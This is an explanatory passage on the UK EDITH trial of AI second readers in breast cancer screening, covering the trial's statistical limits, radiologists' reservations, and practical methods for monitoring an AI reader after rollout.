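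EDITH should settle whether an AI second reader working with real arbitrators finds more cancers than a human one. Simulations could only estimate this. The trial's secondary outcomes include the arbitration rate and the size, type and grade of the cancers. These matter because the investigators want to avoid both unnecessary recalls and overdiagnosis, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). The trial should also produce thousands of dismissed AI flags with known outcomes. If the AI alone flags 3% of the women in its arm, there will be 6,600 such flags, about five times as many as in GEMINI.

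Four companies are supplying software, and each centre will use one randomly chosen product. A difference in results between products could therefore be partly due to differences between the centres, so the investigators also plan to run the participating systems on the same set of mammograms.

The evidence on interval cancers will take longer and may still be inconclusive. Recruitment is due to end in November 2028, and the last women's three-year follow-up would finish in late 2031. If English women have two to three interval cancers per 1,000, each arm will have roughly 450 to 650. Even if the true reduction were 12%, the result would have only about an even chance of being statistically significant. EDITH randomises whole ways of reading, not individual flags, so it won't directly show which operating point is best.

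In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The timetable supports this, because even a clear success would come too late for women waiting for scans now. The second-reader design also still needs experienced people to arbitrate. When the government announced the trial's funding, the College's president, Katharine Halliday, said in *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH* that AI "carries major risks" and called for expert clinical oversight.

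### Monitoring an AI second reader

The EDITH investigators also aim to develop a way of monitoring AI after a national rollout. Programmes that already use AI need a monitoring scheme sooner, and they can build a reasonable one from methods tried in existing studies.

The first step is to record the human's and the AI's opinions before either can influence the other, as in the GEMINI study. Each record should include the AI's score and marks, the operating point, the software version, the X-ray machine, and the arbitrator's provisional and final decisions.

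The log must also record when the AI gave no opinion. In GEMINI, images from 4,992 women (29%) never reached the software because a coding error ended staff sessions after 30 minutes without activity. Two humans read those mammograms anyway. In a programme that relied on the AI as its second reader, the same fault would have left more than a quarter of women with only one reading, unless the programme detected the missing readings and sent the images to another person.

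Programmes should count added and opposed recalls separately, since a rise in one can hide a fall in the other. If a unit screens 2,000 women a month and the AI alone flags 5% of them, the unit would expect 100 flags, give or take about ten, so a jump to 160 would stand out within a month. A change in the number of cancers found would take much longer to detect. At one cancer per 100 flags, the unit would find about 12 in a year, and even a fall to six could be chance. Units using the same software would have to pool their results to judge whether the flags were still worthwhile.

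Agreements need checking too, because an AI and a human can make the same mistake. The clinic checks agreed recalls but not agreed passes. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations, in which letting AI choose the cases for a second reading could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found by screening. The researchers could calculate the 2.7% only because radiologists had already read the examinations, so a clinic using this design would not see which cancers it had missed.

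A simple random sample of agreed passes would have to be very large. Norwegian women whom both radiologists had passed had 1.7 interval cancers per 1,000, and reviewers can see perhaps a quarter of such tumours on the earlier images, so 1,000 rereadings would probably uncover none or one. A more efficient sample would take, say, one in ten of the passes that scored just below the operating point and one in 200 of the rest. Each missed tumour found in the first group would then count as ten, and each in the second as 200. The programme should still reread some low-scoring passes, because a tumour that the AI can't recognise would be among them.

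A programme can measure how often arbitrators uphold correct and incorrect flags by inserting old mammograms with known outcomes into their ordinary work. The flagging rule depends on both rates, which take years to measure from real cases. With 50 known cancers, a programme could distinguish arbitrators who uphold 80% of correct flags from those who uphold 60%, but not from those who uphold 75%. The test cases should be rare enough that arbitrators don't start to expect cancer, and the software must prevent test results from triggering letters to real women.

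A programme should recheck the AI whenever the software or equipment changes. In GEMINI, the share of women the AI flagged was 1.6 percentage points higher than in the earlier test at the same site. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a change in the mammography machine's software may explain the difference. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it, since in a group of 10,889 women it would typically move the rate by only about 0.3 points. The researchers had paused further changes to the machines during the study because their earlier work had shown that such changes could affect the AI.

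A fixed set of old mammograms can test a new version of the AI, but not a new X-ray machine, because those images came from the old one. To test a new machine, de Vries and colleagues suggest realistic breast phantoms, physical models that staff can X-ray before and after the change. The programme can then run the AI silently for several weeks, as in the London test, and adjust the operating point. It should agree in advance who can approve the adjustment, since governance constraints helped prevent GEMINI's team from recalibrating its AI.
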